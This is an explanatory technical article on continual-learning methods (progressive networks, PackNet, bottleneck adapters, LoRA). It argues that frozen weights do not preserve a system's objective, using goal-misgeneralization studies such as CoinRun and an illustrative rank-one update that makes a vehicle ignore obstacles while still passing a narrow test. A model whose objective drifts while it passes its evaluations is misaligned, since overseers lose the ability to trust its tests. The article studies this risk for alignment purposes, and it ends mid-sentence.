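# Frozen subnetworks and adapters: why unchanged weights do not guarantee unchanged goals

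## What freezing preserves and what an objective is

Freezing a neural network means excluding some or all of its weights from further training. Engineers do it so that a network can learn a new task without losing an old one. Several methods use freezing: progressive networks add a new subnetwork for each task, PackNet gives each task its own share of the weights in a single network, and adapter methods train small modules placed in or beside the layers of a frozen model. In each case the weights that served the old task keep their values, but whether the enlarged system still pursues the same goal depends on which part of the system one compares.

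### Catastrophic forgetting and the case for freezing

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function. The weights are stored in the network and stay the same for every input, while the layers' outputs, called activations, vary with the input. A complete run from input to output is called a forward pass. During training, an optimizer runs the network on examples, measures the error with a loss function (or, in reinforcement learning, collects a reward for the network's actions), and shifts each weight a little in the direction that improves the result.

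Nothing in this procedure protects earlier learning. If a network first learns to tell cats from dogs and then trains only on cars and lorries, the optimizer moves the weights to wherever the error on vehicles is low. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi explain in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) that these updates are likely to push the weights away from the values that suited the earlier task, so the network loses its old ability rapidly and drastically, which is called catastrophic forgetting. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed that the effects of many small updates on old tasks would mostly cancel out. But experiments by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and by Ratcliff in 1990 found severe forgetting after only a little training on new data. The same network can learn both tasks when their examples are interleaved, so the forgetting is not caused by a lack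 of capacity.

The problem persists in language models. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) trace much of it to tokens (word fragments) that rarely appear in the new training text, and specifically to their output embeddings, the weights a model uses to score each token as a possible next one. They tested eight settings, with models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. In the seven that trained stably, a one-line change to the optimizer removed between 39.4% and 67.9% of the forgetting.

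Freezing goes further and prevents overwriting altogether. In *Progressive Neural Networks*, Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016) describe the old parameters as "constants for the optimizer", meaning that training cannot change them. The old subnetwork, run by itself on an old input, therefore performs the same computation as before. They conclude from this only that their networks are immune to catastrophic forgetting. They also say that each new subnetwork is "free to reuse, modify or ignore previously learned features".

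Keeping the same weights does not guarantee the same goals, even though training stores what a network has learned in its weights. The unchanged weights belong to the frozen part, the portion of the system that training may not change. Choices come from the composed system, which is the frozen part and all the new modules running together.

### What counts as an objective

A system's objective here means what its choices tend to bring about across situations. Its policy is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions, and its objective is a pattern in the results of that rule. A system can have an objective in this sense without an inner wish or an explicit statement of a goal anywhere in the network.

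This use of "objective" is close to the term "behavioral objective" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). A system's behavioral objective is the one its behaviour appears to optimize, as distinct from any objective that the system represents internally and uses to search among plans. Hubinger and colleagues caution that even a bottle cap has a behavioral objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap, and that knowing this is not useful. Describing a system as having an objective is useful only when the system reaches similar results by different actions in different circumstances, so that knowing the result helps predict the actions.

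An objective is different from the training reward and from the score on an old task, though people easily confuse them. For example, a taxi driver might have passed an examination on the city's streets and now earn a fixed rate per kilometre. Her examination mark is a score on an old task, and the fare is her reward. Her objective is whatever her driving tends to bring about. It might be quick arrivals or long fares, and an observer can find out by watching trips on which the quickest route is not the best paid. If she takes the quickest route anyway, her objective differs from her reward. If she later switches from quick arrivals to long fares, she would still get the same examination mark, because both require the same knowledge of the streets.

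Trained networks can also have objectives that differ from their reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward is ten points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Its objective turned out to be something like moving right.

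Another test in the same study is directly relevant to frozen parts. The system had a critic, which estimates future reward, and an actor, which picks the moves. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, where the coin used to be. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the actor went through it all 114 times it got there. Someone who inspected only the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour. An objective, as the term is used here, is a property of the whole system's choices, and even a well-preserved component may be a poor guide to it.

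The definition is useful only if networks behave consistently in unfamiliar situations. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on 108 agents that had learned to reach coloured shapes in mazes. They placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, running 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. For each agent, they used some of the pairs to give every object a single score. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, although nothing in training had required consistent preferences between pairs. They also found that preferences from a first stage of training persisted after a second stage with a different goal. The second stage fine-tuned the network without freezing it, so an objective can partly survive a change of weights.

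### Five things that can stay the same

"The system has not changed" can mean at least five things. The list below starts with the stored numbers and ends with what the system's choices bring about:

- The frozen weights hold the same values as before.
- The frozen part computes the same function: the same numbers at its own entrance give the same numbers at its exit.
- The frozen part has the same activations on a given outside input, meaning an image, sentence or game screen as it arrives at the composed system.
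- The composed system behaves the same way: it takes the same actions in the same situations.
- The composed system has the same objective.

Unchanged weights give an unchanged function as long as the surrounding arithmetic also stays the same. *Modality-Gated Deep Adapters* (Tonmoy, Hoque and colleagues, 2026) states that exact equality in practice requires the same numerical precision, low-level computing routines and grouping of inputs into batches. Different weights can also give the same function. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer together with all their connections changes the list of weights but not the function.

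The more serious exception is a module inside the layers, such as LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves each original weight matrix frozen and adds a small trainable term to it. Tonmoy and colleagues point out that this preserves the base model's parameters but changes the deployed function on all inputs. Detaching the adapter restores the base model's old function, but users of the composed system run it with the adapter attached.

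The frozen part's activations on an outside input stay the same only if the input also reaches it unaltered and no new module feeds numbers into its layers. A module that rewrites the input can therefore change the activations without changing any weights.

Unchanged activations in the frozen part do not guarantee unchanged behaviour, because a new module can change how they are used. If the new module sits inside the layers, performance on the old task can also suffer. Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning*, analysed a small two-layer network trained on one task. They then froze its first layer and the output layer for that task, and trained a low-rank addition to the first layer on a second task. The addition started at zero, so it initially changed nothing. During training, the network lost some accuracy on the first task, though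 much less than under ordinary fine-tuning, and the drop was larger for higher-rank additions. Progressive networks avoid this damage because the old subnetwork can run without the new ones, provided that the system is given the task's identity.

Two systems that act identically in every possible situation have the same objective by definition. The converse does not hold, since systems with the same objective may act differently because one is more skilful. But people can only compare behaviour in the situations they test, and systems that act the same there may still act differently elsewhere and have different objectives.

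Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) make this precise in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Let $S$ be the set of conditions that occur in training, $U$ the intended goal and $\tilde U$ some other goal. Training is ambiguous between the two goals if, under every condition in $S$, exactly the same policies are best for both. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, every door in the training mazes is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" call for the same moves. They call for different moves only in a maze with blue doors and red furniture. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method may return any agent that does best on $S$, it may return one that pursues $\tilde U$ outside $S$, provided the two goals diverge sharply there. The proof shows that this can happen, not how likely it is. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and whether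 they favour the intended one is an empirical question.

Knowing an agent's goal is not always enough to predict its behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to maximize an outcome score and has learned exactly how each treatment turns out among its usual patients. It then meets patients who take another drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. The paper constructs two internal models of the disease that fit all the earlier observations equally well. Under one model, the first and second treatments score 0.2 and 0.8 on average in the new patients. Under the other, they score 0.8 and 0.4, so the AI's choice depends on which model it has learned. Bellot and colleagues also derive conditions under which past behaviour does rule out some choices in a new environment,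 but in this example it rules out neither treatment.

Even careful researchers can come close to the doubtful inference that unchanged weights mean unchanged goals. In *Composing Sparse Attention via Learned Grouping*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) froze all the original weights of several language models and trained only small gates that determine which distant words in a text can influence each other. They write that "the model retains everything it knew". Under the label "alignment preservation" (alignment is the fit between a model's behaviour and what its developers intend), they report that an instruction-following model scored the same on three standard benchmarks and rose from 39.7 to 40.0 on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions.

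Their claim is stronger than an inference from frozen weights alone because it also rests on measurements, but these are scores on particular tests. On a related model without instruction tuning, accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 40.6% to 39.3%, and the error in predicting the text of books rose slightly under the faster setting, so the composed system was not behaving identically. The method always lets nearby words influence each other, and many benchmark questions are short, so the new gates may have had little effect, which could explain the exact matches.

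### Why a frozen part does not fix the objective

The general argument needs only one line of notation. Let $x$ be what the composed system observes, $f$ the frozen part, and $h$ a new module that receives both the observation and the frozen part's output and then chooses an action $a$:

$$a = h(x, f(x))$$

Training holds $f$ constant and adjusts $h$. Let $\pi$ be any policy, including one that works directly against the old task. In the extreme case where $h(x, z) = \pi(x)$ for every $z$, the output of $h$ does not depend on $f$, and the composed system follows $\pi$ exactly even though every frozen weight is unchanged.

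A new module can also invert the old objective. Suppose $f$ scores each available action by how well it serves the old task, and the old system took the action with the highest score. A new module that takes the action with the lowest score turns the system against that task, using only the frozen part's output. Freezing $f$ does not prevent this, and the more accurate its scores are, the more reliably the composed system finds the worst action for the old task.

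Reuse for another purpose lies between these extremes. The taxi driver can use the same knowledge of the streets equally well to arrive quickly or to run up long fares, and a frozen network that recognises objects or predicts the next screen of a game can likewise serve many purposes. Rusu and colleagues designed for this range of uses. They assume nothing about how the tasks in a sequence relate, and note that the tasks may be "orthogonal or even adversarial".

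Giving $h$ direct access to $x$ makes some difference. If the new module receives only $f(x)$, the system computes $h(f(x))$ and must take the same action for any two observations that $f$ maps to the same output. The frozen part then limits which situations the system can distinguish, but not how it acts on those distinctions, and the inversion above still works.

Freezing $f$ leaves $h$ unconstrained, but that does not mean $h$ will change the objective. A small module cannot represent every policy, and training selects among those it can represent according to the reward and the data. Many new modules will be harmless. But if the objective does stay the same, it is because of the new module's size, inputs or training, and someone has to check those separately.

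A new module can also sit in front of the frozen part. Call it $g$:

$$a = f(g(x))$$

Here the frozen part produces the final output, so the composed system can only produce outputs that $f$ gives for some input. But $g$ can trigger any action that $f$ would take in some situation by presenting $f$ with that situation, whatever the real one is. Similarly, a dispatcher can redirect a taxi driver by rewriting the addresses on her slips, while she still drives to whatever address she is given. The limit on outputs gives useful protection when $f$ can produce only a few outputs, all of them safe, but very little when its range of outputs is wide.

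Both formulas also apply inside a network. A frozen network with $L$ layers is a composition, $f = f_L \circ \cdots \circ f_1$, in which each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. A trainable module placed between two layers comes after one frozen function and before another. It can therefore change both how the earlier layers' output is used and what input the later layers receive, within a single forward pass.

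## Progressive networks and PackNet

Progressive networks (2016) and PackNet (2017) are early methods for freezing what a network has learned. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places both among the classical methods of continual learning, the study of how networks learn tasks one after another. With either method, a network can give exactly the same outputs on an old task after learning new ones, but only under certain conditions. None of these conditions restricts the policy the system follows on a new task.

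### A column for each task

A progressive network starts as an ordinary network with $L$ layers, which Rusu and colleagues call a column. They train it on the first task until it stops improving and then freeze all its weights. For the second task they add another column with random starting weights. Each layer of the new column receives activations from the layer below it and, through trainable lateral connections, from the corresponding lower layer in the old column. Each later column receives lateral connections from all earlier columns.

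Let $h_i^{(k)}$ be the activations of layer $i$ in column $k$. Then

$$h_i^{(k)} = \phi\left(\sum_{j=1}^{k-1} U_i^{(k:j)} h_{i-1}^{(j)} + W_i^{(k)} h_{i-1}^{(k)}\right)$$

Here $W_i^{(k)}$ holds the column's own weights, $U_i^{(k:j)}$ holds the lateral weights from column $j$ to column $k$, and the function $\phi$ replaces negative numbers with zero in the intermediate layers. All columns receive the same outside input, $h_0$. While column $k$ trains, only its own $W$ and $U$ matrices change.

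The sum runs only over earlier columns, so it is empty for the first column. That column's first layer depends only on the input and frozen weights, so it gives the same activations as before on the same input. Each later layer depends only on the activations below it and on frozen weights, so its activations don't change either. The same is true of the second column once it is frozen, because everything it receives is already fixed. This requires one-way connections as well as frozen weights, because a connection from the new column back into an old one could change the old activations even if every old weight kept its value.

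In practice, Rusu and colleagues replace each plain lateral connection with a small trainable network that rescales the old activations, compresses them into fewer numbers and passes the result to the new layer. They call this small network an adapter, although it sits between columns rather than inside a single frozen network.

In reinforcement learning, the last layer of each column gives a probability for every available action, so each column has its own policy. In the equation, layer $i$ of the new column receives layer $i-1$ of the old one, so the highest old layer that the new column can use is layer $L-1$. The old column's last layer, which contains its action probabilities, does not feed into any other layer. When the new column is acting, the old policy is still stored intact, but it does not directly influence what the system does.

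### Transfer on Pong, Atari and mazes

Rusu and colleagues tested whether old columns help with new tasks in three groups of video games. The first group contained altered versions of Pong, with added noise, a black or white background, or a picture that was zoomed or flipped horizontally, vertically or both. For the second group, they trained columns on the Atari games Pong, River Raid and Seaquest, then added a column for one of twelve other Atari games. The third group, Labyrinth, contained three-dimensional mazes in which the agent collects items.

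They measured the average score per episode over all of training and expressed it as a percentage of the score of a single column trained from scratch on the target game. A transfer score of 200% means twice that column's average score during training, which can reflect faster learning as well as a better final result. They averaged the best three of 25 runs, each with its own random seed and randomly chosen training settings. The table gives mean transfer scores, with medians in brackets.

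| System | Pong variants | Atari | Labyrinth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretrained column, only the output layer retrained | 35% (7%) | 41% (21%) | 88% (85%) |
| One pretrained column, all layers fine-tuned | 181% (160%) | 133% (110%) | 235% (112%) |
| Two columns, the first random and frozen | 134% (131%) | 96% (95%) | 185% (108%) |
| Progressive network, two columns | 209% (169%) | 132% (112%) | 491% (115%) |
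| Progressive network, three columns | 222% (183%) | 140% (111%) | not reported |
| Progressive network, four columns | not reported | 141% (116%) | not reported |

The network with a random first column is a control for size, because it has as many weights as the two-column progressive network but no knowledge from an earlier task. The difference between its 134% on Pong and the progressive network's 209% is therefore evidence that the learned features helped. The advantage over full fine-tuning is less consistent. The two-column network has no such advantage on Atari, and in Labyrinth its median is only 115%, so its very high mean comes from a few tasks with large gains.

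The first row of the table shows that a frozen part can limit a new module. Retraining only the output layer usually failed, even between versions of Pong, because the frozen layers did not supply the features the new game required. A new column avoids this limit by learning its own features from the raw input. On Atari, transfer was worst when the new column relied entirely on old visual features and best when it added new ones to them. Rusu and colleagues suggest that old features may quickly lead training to a mediocre solution, or may be good enough to produce a working policy, which then stops exploring.

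### Old features under a new policy

To find out which old features a new column used, Rusu and colleagues injected random noise into one layer of one column and measured how much noise it took to halve the game score. This was slow, so for most of the analysis they used a mathematical approximation. For feature $m$ in layer $i$ of column $k$, they calculated how strongly the probability of the chosen action responds to a small change in that feature:

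$$\hat F_i^{(k)}(m,m) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log \pi(a \mid s)}{\partial \hat h_{i,m}^{(k)}}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$, $\hat h$ is the activation after rescaling to a common range, and the average covers the situations the trained system encounters. Dividing by the sum over all columns gives each column's share of the sensitivity.

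In horizontally flipped Pong, where the paddle and ball appear in mirrored positions, the new column reused the old column's low-level and mid-level visual features but largely relearned the next layer, which combines these features to choose a move. In zoomed Pong, it reused the low-level features and learned new mid-level ones. A single first-layer filter was enough to detect the ball's motion and the paddle's position in the original, flipped and zoomed games.

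The same frozen features thus served a different policy. The objective did not change, however, because both versions of Pong reward the same thing. The objective also stays the same across the mazes, which differ in layout and items but always award points for apples and strawberries and deduct points for mushrooms and lemons.

Kushawaha, Swikir and Abu-Dakka (2026), in *LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts*, built a progressive network in which a trainable gate between 0 and 1 scales each lateral connection. They trained a real robot arm on six skills, the last of which was closing a box. In the final column, 80% of the measured signal came from older columns: 53% from those for the five earlier real-world skills, which included opening the box, and 27% from those for skills learned in simulation.

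These percentages compare the sizes of signals, which may not match their effects on the robot's movements, and the 53% combines all five skills. Still, freezing did not prevent the column for closing the box from drawing most of its input from frozen columns, including one trained for the opposite result.

### Several tasks in one set of weights

PackNet avoids the growth of progressive networks by exploiting the fact that large networks have more weights than they need. Mallya and Lazebnik (2017), in *PackNet*, start with a network trained on a first task and proceed as follows:

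1. In each layer, set the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero. They remove 50% or 75% of the weights in this way, which is called pruning.
2. Retrain the surviving weights briefly on the same task to recover most of the lost accuracy, then freeze them.
3. Train the freed weights on the next task, with the frozen weights also active.
4. Prune and retrain the new task's weights in the same way, without touching the older ones.
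5. Store a mask that records which weights each task uses, and repeat until the tasks or the free weights run out.

The example below uses a filter with four weights and invented numbers. The filter multiplies each weight by the matching number in the input $(1, 2, 1, 3)$ and adds the results.

| Step | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on task 1 | (0.8, −0.1, 0.5, 0.2) | 1.7 |
| Half of the weights pruned | (0.8, 0, 0.5, 0) | 1.3 |
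| Survivors retrained, then frozen | (0.9, 0, 0.6, 0) | 1.5 |
| Freed weights trained on task 2 | (0.9, 0.4, 0.6, −0.7) | 0.2 |
| Smaller new weight pruned, the other retrained | (0.9, 0, 0.6, −0.8) | −0.9 |

The mask for task 1 is $(1, 0, 1, 0)$. Multiplying the final weights by it gives $(0.9, 0, 0.6, 0)$ and an output of 1.5, the same as when the weights for task 1 were frozen. The mask does not restore the original output of 1.7, because pruning and retraining changed the function before the weights were frozen. The mask for task 2 is $(1, 0, 1, 1)$, which gives −0.9, and the usual nonlinear function turns this into zero. Both frozen weights are active under both masks, but the one new weight switches the filter off for task 2 on this input. The second position remains free for a third task.

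The mask has to be in place before the network runs, because there is no way to separate the contributions of the old and new weights after a filter's output passes through the nonlinear function. Each forward pass can therefore handle only one task.

Mallya and Lazebnik also tried a version that prunes whole filters and blocks every connection from new filters to old ones. The old filters then give the same outputs even while the new ones are running, as in a progressive network. But they could remove only about 30% of the filters without losing substantial accuracy, which left room for just one more task. The error on that task, which was recognising car models, was 34.78%, compared with 13.97% when they pruned individual weights.

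### Errors on old and added tasks

Mallya and Lazebnik's main experiments began with VGG-16, an image-recognition network trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They pruned the network by 75% and added three tasks: recognising bird species, car models and flowers. The table shows the percentage of images for which the network's first answer was wrong.

| Dataset | Only a new output layer | Learning without Forgetting | PackNet | Separate network for each task |
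|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 28.42% | 39.23% | 30.87% | 28.42% |
| Birds | 36.76% | 30.42% | 24.95% | 22.57% |
| Cars | 56.42% | 22.97% | 15.75% | 13.97% |
| Flowers | 20.50% | 15.21% | 9.75% | 8.65% |

PackNet's ImageNet error rose from 28.42% to 30.87% when the researchers pruned and retrained the network, then stayed there however many tasks they added. Pruning only 50% of the weights raised ImageNet error less, to 29.33%, but left fewer weights for later tasks and increased the error on cars to 18.08%. The complete system took up 595 megabytes, compared with 2,173 for four separate networks.

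Learning without Forgetting, an earlier method, lets all the old weights change. During training, it penalises the network when its responses to the new images differ from the original network's. This protects old behaviour only as far as the new images resemble the old ones. In Mallya and Lazebnik's experiments, which used their own implementation of the method, errors on earlier tasks kept rising with each added dataset. Freezing the old weights protected the earlier scores better, and scores on the new tasks were also better.

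Because PackNet's network has a fixed size, later tasks have fewer weights available. VGG-16 has about 134 million weights in the layers that PackNet divides. With 50% pruning after the initial task and 75% after each added task, the first added task keeps about 17 million weights and the second about 13 million. The error on the cars task rose from 16.00% when it was added first to 19.91% when it was added third.

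### The exact conditions

In a progressive network, an old column is guaranteed to give the same output on the same input as long as the old weights stay fixed and no signal flows back from newer columns. Someone must also tell the system which column to use, and Rusu and colleagues list this need for a task label among the limitations of their method.

A function that hasn't changed is also useful only on suitable inputs. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Malagón, Ceberio and Lozano, 2024) requires that a module's input distribution stay the same after its weights are frozen. This is hard to ensure in a game, because the screens an old column receives depend on the moves made by the column that is playing.

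PackNet's guarantee starts only after the first round of pruning and retraining, and it covers more than the filter weights. Mallya and Lazebnik also freeze the biases, which are constants that each layer adds to its results. In networks with batch normalisation, which rescales activations by their mean and spread, they freeze the learned scaling factors and the running averages too. The averages are easy to overlook because they normally update as training data pass through the network, not through the optimizer. If left unfrozen, they can drift and alter the old function even when every weight is frozen.

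Some optimizers can also change locked weights whose current gradient is zero, either by continuing earlier updates (momentum) or by shrinking all weights (weight decay). *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), a study of radar signals, describes how PackNet guards against this by restoring the locked weights after every optimizer step. Each task also has its own output layer, so recovering the old function requires both the old output layer and the old mask.

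With all this in place, forgetting can be zero. Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Continual World*, tested PackNet on a sequence of 20 tasks for a simulated robot arm, made up of ten different tasks that each appeared twice. Their forgetting measure is

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[p_i(i\Delta) - p_i(T)\right]$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks, $p_i(t)$ is the success rate on task $i$ at time $t$, $\Delta$ is the training time for each task and $T$ is the end of the whole sequence. PackNet had an average success rate of 0.80 and forgetting of 0.00, while ordinary fine-tuning had 0.05 and 0.73.

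These results depend on a correct task label. The arm observes twelve numbers, the coordinates of its gripper and of nearby objects, and Wołczyk and colleagues note that it cannot infer the task from them. The same observation can therefore require different movements in different tasks, and only the label determines which mask and output layer the network uses. If the label is missing or wrong, the network may fail to use a skill it still has. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) distinguish this failure from forgetting in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*.

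The measure also doesn't reflect the objectives of new tasks, because it only compares each task's score with a later score on the same task under the same mask. If task 20 rewarded the arm for undoing what it did in task 1, PackNet could learn to do so and $F$ would still be zero.

The frozen part usually leaves out the critic, which estimates future reward and is the component most closely tied to the old reward. Wołczyk and colleagues found it better to protect only the actor and let the critic adapt freely to each new task. Kushawaha and colleagues discard the critics once a column is finished. These systems preserve a way of acting that once earned reward, but not the network's estimate of how much reward to expect.

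### What later methods kept

In a progressive network, the number of weights grows with the square of the number of tasks, because every new column connects to all the earlier ones. Malagón and colleagues later made the growth linear by passing on only the earlier policies' outputs, not their hidden layers. Their system had a success rate of 0.94 in the game Freeway, compared with 0.47 for a progressive network and 0.51 for PackNet. Kushawaha and colleagues kept the columns but made the lateral connections much smaller. Their system's average success rate on twelve simulated robot tasks was 97.8%, compared with 77.4% for the original progressive network and 90.3% for separate policies trained from scratch.

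PackNet averaged only 23.2% on those twelve tasks, with no successes on the last seven in the list. Since its masks prevent forgetting, it probably never learned these tasks, perhaps for lack of free weights. It scored 0.80 in *Continual World*, which suggests that its ability to learn new tasks depends heavily on the set-up, even though its protection of old tasks does not.

PackNet's idea of giving each task its own subnetwork has also been applied to language models. In *Functional Subnetwork Localization for Efficient Continual Learning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sort training examples into six kinds of thinking, such as remembering and evaluating, and for each kind update only the weights that respond most strongly to it. The six sets of weights overlap by less than 0.002%, but the researchers warn that this does not prove the sets function independently.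 The method reduces interference, but unlike PackNet it keeps changing the model's original weights, so it does not guarantee that an old function can be recovered.

Meinert and colleagues object to freezing itself because it preserves old abilities but prevents them from being revised later. If a frozen part contains a mistake, only a new module can correct the system's behaviour. Designers therefore cannot simply forbid new modules to override old ones, since that would protect good policies but also prevent new modules from repairing bad ones.

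Later methods most often keep the division between a stable shared network and small task-specific parts used in progressive networks and PackNet. In their paper on *LibContinual*, a software library for comparing continual-learning methods, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe how the field moved from dividing up networks trained from scratch to freezing a large pretrained model and training small modules for it. These modules are commonly low-rank adapters, which add far fewer weights than a new progressive-network column and, unlike PackNet, do not require pruning the original model first.

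## Adapters and low-rank updates

An adapter sits inside the frozen network and alters the signals that pass through, whereas a progressive-network column runs beside the frozen part. This lets a new task use the whole frozen network with very few extra weights, but the frozen layers no longer produce their old activations while the adapter is in place.

### Bottleneck adapters

In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (2019), Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues added adapters to BERT, which, like most language models, is a transformer. Each transformer layer has an attention sublayer, which combines information from different tokens, and a feedforward sublayer, which processes each token separately. The researchers placed one adapter after each sublayer.

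The adapter receives a list of $d$ activations, $z$. It compresses them to $m$ numbers, applies a nonlinear function $\phi$, expands the result back to $d$ numbers and adds it to the original list:

$$z' = z + W_{\text{up}}\,\phi(W_{\text{down}}\,z + b_1) + b_2$$

The two matrices and two lists of biases contain $2md + d + m$ trainable numbers. With $d = 1{,}024$ and $m = 64$, that makes 132,160, compared with more than a million in a single 1,024 by 1,024 matrix. They all start close to zero, so $z'$ is almost equal to $z$ and the network initially behaves almost as it did without the adapter. Houlsby and colleagues found that training could fail if the adapter initially changed $z$ too much.

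They also trained a new output layer for each task and new parameters for layer normalisation, a step that rescales activations. Everything else stayed frozen. On GLUE, a standard set of language tests, the adapted models had a mean score of 80.0, compared with 80.4 for full fine-tuning, which trains every weight. Together, the adapted models for nine tasks took up 1.3 times the size of BERT, while nine fully fine-tuned copies would take up nine times.

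Houlsby and colleagues write that such a model has "perfect memory of previous tasks". This is true of what the system stores. The adapters for different tasks do not interact, so loading the old task's adapters, normalisation parameters and output layer restores the old function. As in PackNet, this requires knowing which task the system faces. But Houlsby and colleagues also explain that training can use adapters to "change the distribution of activations throughout the network", so the model does not compute the old function while a new task's adapters are in place.

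### LoRA and merging

Bottleneck adapters add steps to every forward pass. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, measured delays of 21% and 30% for two adapter designs in a version of GPT-2 that processed one short text at a time. Their alternative adds a trainable term to the weight matrix itself. For a frozen matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the layer computes

$$y = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$$

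Here $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns. $A$ reduces the input to $r$ numbers, and $B$ turns those numbers into changes to the $d$ outputs. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take, so $BA$ has rank at most $r$. The constant $\alpha$ scales the update.

$A$ starts with random values and $B$ with zeros, so their product is zero and the model is initially unchanged. If both started at zero, neither would train, because the gradient of each matrix is proportional to the other.

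For a $d \times k$ matrix, LoRA at rank $r$ trains $r(d+k)$ numbers instead of $dk$. With a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, this is 131,072 instead of 16,777,216, or less than 1%. Hu and colleagues adapted two attention matrices in each layer of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 at rank 4. The adapter took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the model. Storing a hundred customised versions as adapters with one shared copy of the model would take about 354 gigabytes, instead of 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

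The restriction on what LoRA can do to a layer comes from its rank. If $r$ is as large as the smaller of $d$ and $k$, then $BA$ can be any $d \times k$ matrix. For any replacement matrix $W'$, some choice of $A$ and $B$ makes $BA$ equal to $W' - W$. The adapted layer then behaves exactly as if $W'$ had replaced $W$, so freezing $W$ does not limit the layer.

After training, engineers can merge the adapter by computing $W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ and storing the result as a single matrix. The merged model runs as fast as the original, but its weights differ from $W$, even though training never changed $W$. Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting the same term recovers $W$, so anyone who has kept the adapter can restore the old weights, up to rounding. "Frozen" describes how engineers trained such a model, and a user who downloads the merged file may not have the frozen weights.

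### Frozen layers with changed inputs

An adapter in one layer changes the inputs to all later layers. Those layers still compute the same functions if their weights are frozen, but their outputs can change.

Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, separates the two sources of change exactly. Let the rows of $K$ be a layer's inputs before training, with weights $W$, and let $K'$ and $W'$ be its inputs and weights afterwards. Then

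$$K'W' - KW = K(W' - W) + (K' - K)W'$$

The first term on the right comes from changes to the layer's own weights and is zero in a frozen layer. The second comes from changes to the layer's inputs, and freezing the layer does not remove it.

Wu measured this effect in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a language model with 48 layers. Besides its ordinary weights, the model has a large table of stored vectors for short sequences of tokens, which it reads in its second layer. Wu froze everything except entries in this table and trained them on seven tasks in a row, each on forming correct word endings in a different language. Wu then compared the model's activations on mathematics problems with those of the original model. The activations did not change at layer 1, but the change was 4% of the size of the original activations at layer 12, 9% at layer 24 and 36% at layer 48, although the ordinary weights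 in these layers had not changed.

When Wu instead trained LoRA adapters throughout the network, activations at the last layer changed by 81% with a new adapter merged after each task and by 100% with one adapter shared by all seven tasks. With the shared adapter, the model's error in predicting the text of correct mathematics solutions fell from 0.89 to 0.79, while its error on code rose from 0.20 to 0.28. A large change in activations is therefore weak evidence of harm and even weaker evidence of a new objective.

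A progressive network preserves more than LoRA does, because its old columns still produce their old activations while a new column determines the actions. Recovering the old activations with LoRA requires removing the adapter, which also removes the new skill.

### A rank-one update that reverses a choice

A small example shows how an update can change behaviour without changing the result of a test. A vehicle's control system receives two numbers, which measure the strength of the evidence for an obstacle and for a clear road. It multiplies them by a frozen matrix $W$, which is the 2-by-2 identity and so leaves them unchanged. The vehicle brakes if the first output is larger and drives on if the second is larger.

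Now add a LoRA update of rank one, with $\alpha/r = 1$:

$$W + BA = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\ 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1 & 0\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

| Input | Old output | Old action | New output | New action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
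| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | Brake | (0, 1) | Drive on |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | Drive on | (0, 1) | Drive on |
| (2, 1) | (2, 1) | Brake | (0, 3) | Drive on |
| (1, 2) | (1, 2) | Drive on | (0, 3) | Drive on |

The vehicle now keeps driving however strong the evidence for an obstacle is, even though the frozen matrix has not changed. An engineer who tested only the clear road, $(0, 1)$, would get the same two output numbers as before. Adding $(1, 2)$ to the test would not reveal the change if the engineer recorded only the actions.

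The test misses the change because $A$ reads only the first number of the input. On $(0, 1)$ that number is zero, so the update contributes nothing. More generally, any matrix update $D$ consists of a set of input directions $v_j$ to which it responds, each with a strength $\sigma_j$, called a singular value. Wu shows that the total squared change in a layer's output over a set of inputs, the rows of $K$, is

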